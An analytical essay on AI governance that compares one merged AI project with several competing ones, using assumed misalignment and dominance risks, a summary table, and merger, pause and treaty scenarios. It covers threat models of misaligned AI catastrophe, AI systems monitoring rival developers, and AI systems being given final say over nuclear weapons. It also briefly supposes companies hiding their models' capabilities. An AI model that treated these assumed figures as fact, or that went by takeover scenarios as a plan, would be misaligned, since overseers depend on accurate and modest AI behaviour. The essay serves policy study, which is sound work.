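Suppose that aligning AI is hard and no common rule limits the pace of development. Rivals can still expose a chief executive's plot, but they offer less protection against the AI itself, since their own systems may have the same flaw. Each project's leaders also know that slowing down alone would mostly help their competitors. If m is 15 percent for one unhurried project and 40 percent for three racing ones, the losses are 25.6 and 43.0 percent. Three projects would then be the better choice only if dominance were at least about 1.6 times as bad as a catastrophe.

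A binding common rule reverses the result, even if alignment is just as hard. If the rule lowers m for three projects to 18 percent, which still includes a little extra risk because each project can fail in its own way, the loss falls to 22.1 percent and three projects are better than one. Three projects come out ahead only if the rule removes nearly three quarters of the extra danger that racing added.

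All the checks can work under such a rule, and some get stronger. In *AI 2040*, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything each developer's systems do and report anything suspicious to people. The new weak point is a regulator with wide discretion over who may train a model.

This comparison assumes that the single project is unhurried. If it were built to beat a foreign rival, its m might be closer to 40 percent than to 15, and the case for a single project would disappear.

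### When governments control or compete

A president might control every domestic project without merging them, through contracts, secrecy orders and threats. The companies could still expose one another's secret loyalties, but they couldn't restrain the government itself. 80,000 Hours warns that more oversight of companies makes a corporate power grab harder but one by officials easier. The president could also order every company to slow down or to hurry, so the race would depend on what he wants. If he slowed three projects, m might be 6 percent and d 13 percent, and the loss would be 12.1 percent, the same as for one project in the baseline.

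The number of projects then hardly matters, and protection has to come from courts, the legislature, or allies that hold some of the chips. A reader commenting under the announcement of *AI 2040* objects that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the companies, and doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. If the reader is right, a country that starts in any of the other situations could end up in this one.

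When a foreign rival is close behind, domestic companies can still check a plotter at home, and the foreign project makes it harder for anyone to dominate the whole world. But the race with that rival continues however many domestic projects there are. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a race might lead countries to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. It would also be hard to judge who was ahead, because AI capability can't be counted as missiles can, and two sides that both expect to win are more likely to fight. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American merger justified as a way to beat China could start such a race.

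*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the two countries as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In a single round, both choose sabotage, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misaligned AI. So a high m might make an agreement easier to reach, if both governments believe that m is high.

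I have to count dominance by the foreign power in d as well, because citizens would lose their say either way.

That gives d an assumed value of 20 percent with one domestic project and 14 percent with three. The foreign race keeps m high in both cases, at 12 and 14 percent. The losses are nearly equal, at 20.8 percent for one project and 20.0 for three. If a merger created a longer lead, and the project used that lead to slow down, m for one project might fall to 8 percent and its loss to 17.2. But the merger may be unnecessary. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely follows American progress, so America could slow China's companies by slowing its own.

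All the values of m and d below are assumptions, with w at 0.5 throughout.

| Situation | Checks that still work | One project (m, d) | Three projects (m, d) | Loss with one | Loss with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress, small leads | All | 2%, 10% | 3%, 2% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Fast takeoff, close field | Exposure and defence; selling and switching weaken | 6%, 25% | 12%, 10% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
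| Fast takeoff, one project months ahead | Separation only | 6%, 25% | 10%, 22% | 17.8% | 19.9% |
| High misalignment risk, no common rule | Most checks on people, few on AI | 15%, 25% | 40%, 10% | 25.6% | 43.0% |
| High misalignment risk, binding common rule | All, if the regulator has limited discretion | 15%, 25% | 18%, 10% | 25.6% | 22.1% |
| Government controls every domestic project | Checks on companies, not on the government | 5%, 15% | 6%, 13% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
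| Close foreign rival | All at home, if the projects stay independent | 12%, 20% | 14%, 14% | 20.8% | 20.0% |

### Keeping several projects, then merging or pausing

Since the balance changes as AI develops, a government might keep several projects while AI is fairly weak and merge them when it becomes dangerous. Forethought considers the period between human-level and superintelligent AI crucial, when safety work is especially valuable.

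In the baseline, suppose a late merger leaves m at 6 percent, slightly above the 5 percent of an early merger because the projects raced at first. If the merged project has a 10 percent chance of dominance, the loss is 10.7 percent, almost the same as if the three projects never merged. If that chance is 15 percent, as it is after an early merger, the loss is about 13 percent, which is worse than merging early or never merging. If the three projects instead paused together and stayed separate, with m and d both at 6 percent, the loss would be 8.8 percent.

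A merger would also have to happen quickly. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff falls in its last three months. A government that waited for the halfway point would have those three months to pass a law, defend it in court and combine the companies' data centres and staff. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the Defense Production Act might speed this up, but a president taking over every AI developer with emergency powers would be close to the danger that pluralism is supposed to prevent.

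Companies that expected a merger would prepare for it. The leader could bargain for a large role in the new project, as Apex does in 80,000 Hours' story, where it gets three of the nine seats on the government's council. Others might hurry to improve their bargaining position, or hide what their models could do to avoid triggering the merger.

Undoing the merger would be harder still. A company that had given up its researchers, chips and code would have fallen behind the merged project, and after a year of fast progress its old models would be useless as a check on that project. To start again, it would need recent weights and a large share of the chips, but the people who controlled them would lose power by handing them over. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would have little effect if AI did the work and the fighting. An AI-run government could also preserve a dictator's values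 after his death.

The merger would be easier to reverse if each company kept its own staff, a copy of the latest weights and a reserved supply of chips, and if the law set an end date. But the companies would then remain separate in most important ways, and the arrangement would be much like a rule that applied to all of them.

A joint pause leaves the companies in place, but it can last only as long as the lead over foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses that estimate to ask whether a regulator could limit the delay to a year and also keep the monthly hazard near 1 percent. Without further safety research, the final model in his scenario is about 57 times too dangerous. Halving the danger takes 2.9 months with every chip devoted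 to safety research, so a 57-fold reduction, or nearly six halvings, takes about 17 months, which is longer than the limit.

That fits into the 30 months available, which combine an 18-month full-speed takeoff with a year of delay. Because computing power keeps growing during the delay, a developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety. But no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

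Kokotajlo points out that if a deal for a long pause collapsed after years of chip production, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. *AI 2040* therefore has China build its new data centres in Canada and America build its in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips before its rival could seize them. Astral Codex Ten still warns against waiting too long, since the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and even the longest-lived arms treaties with Russia eventually lapsed.

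Under the plan, companies pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when systems are at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that the AI can refuse to take part in a coup. That step would be hard to reverse, and from then on the protection depends on the AI being aligned rather than on rival companies. If alignment remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.
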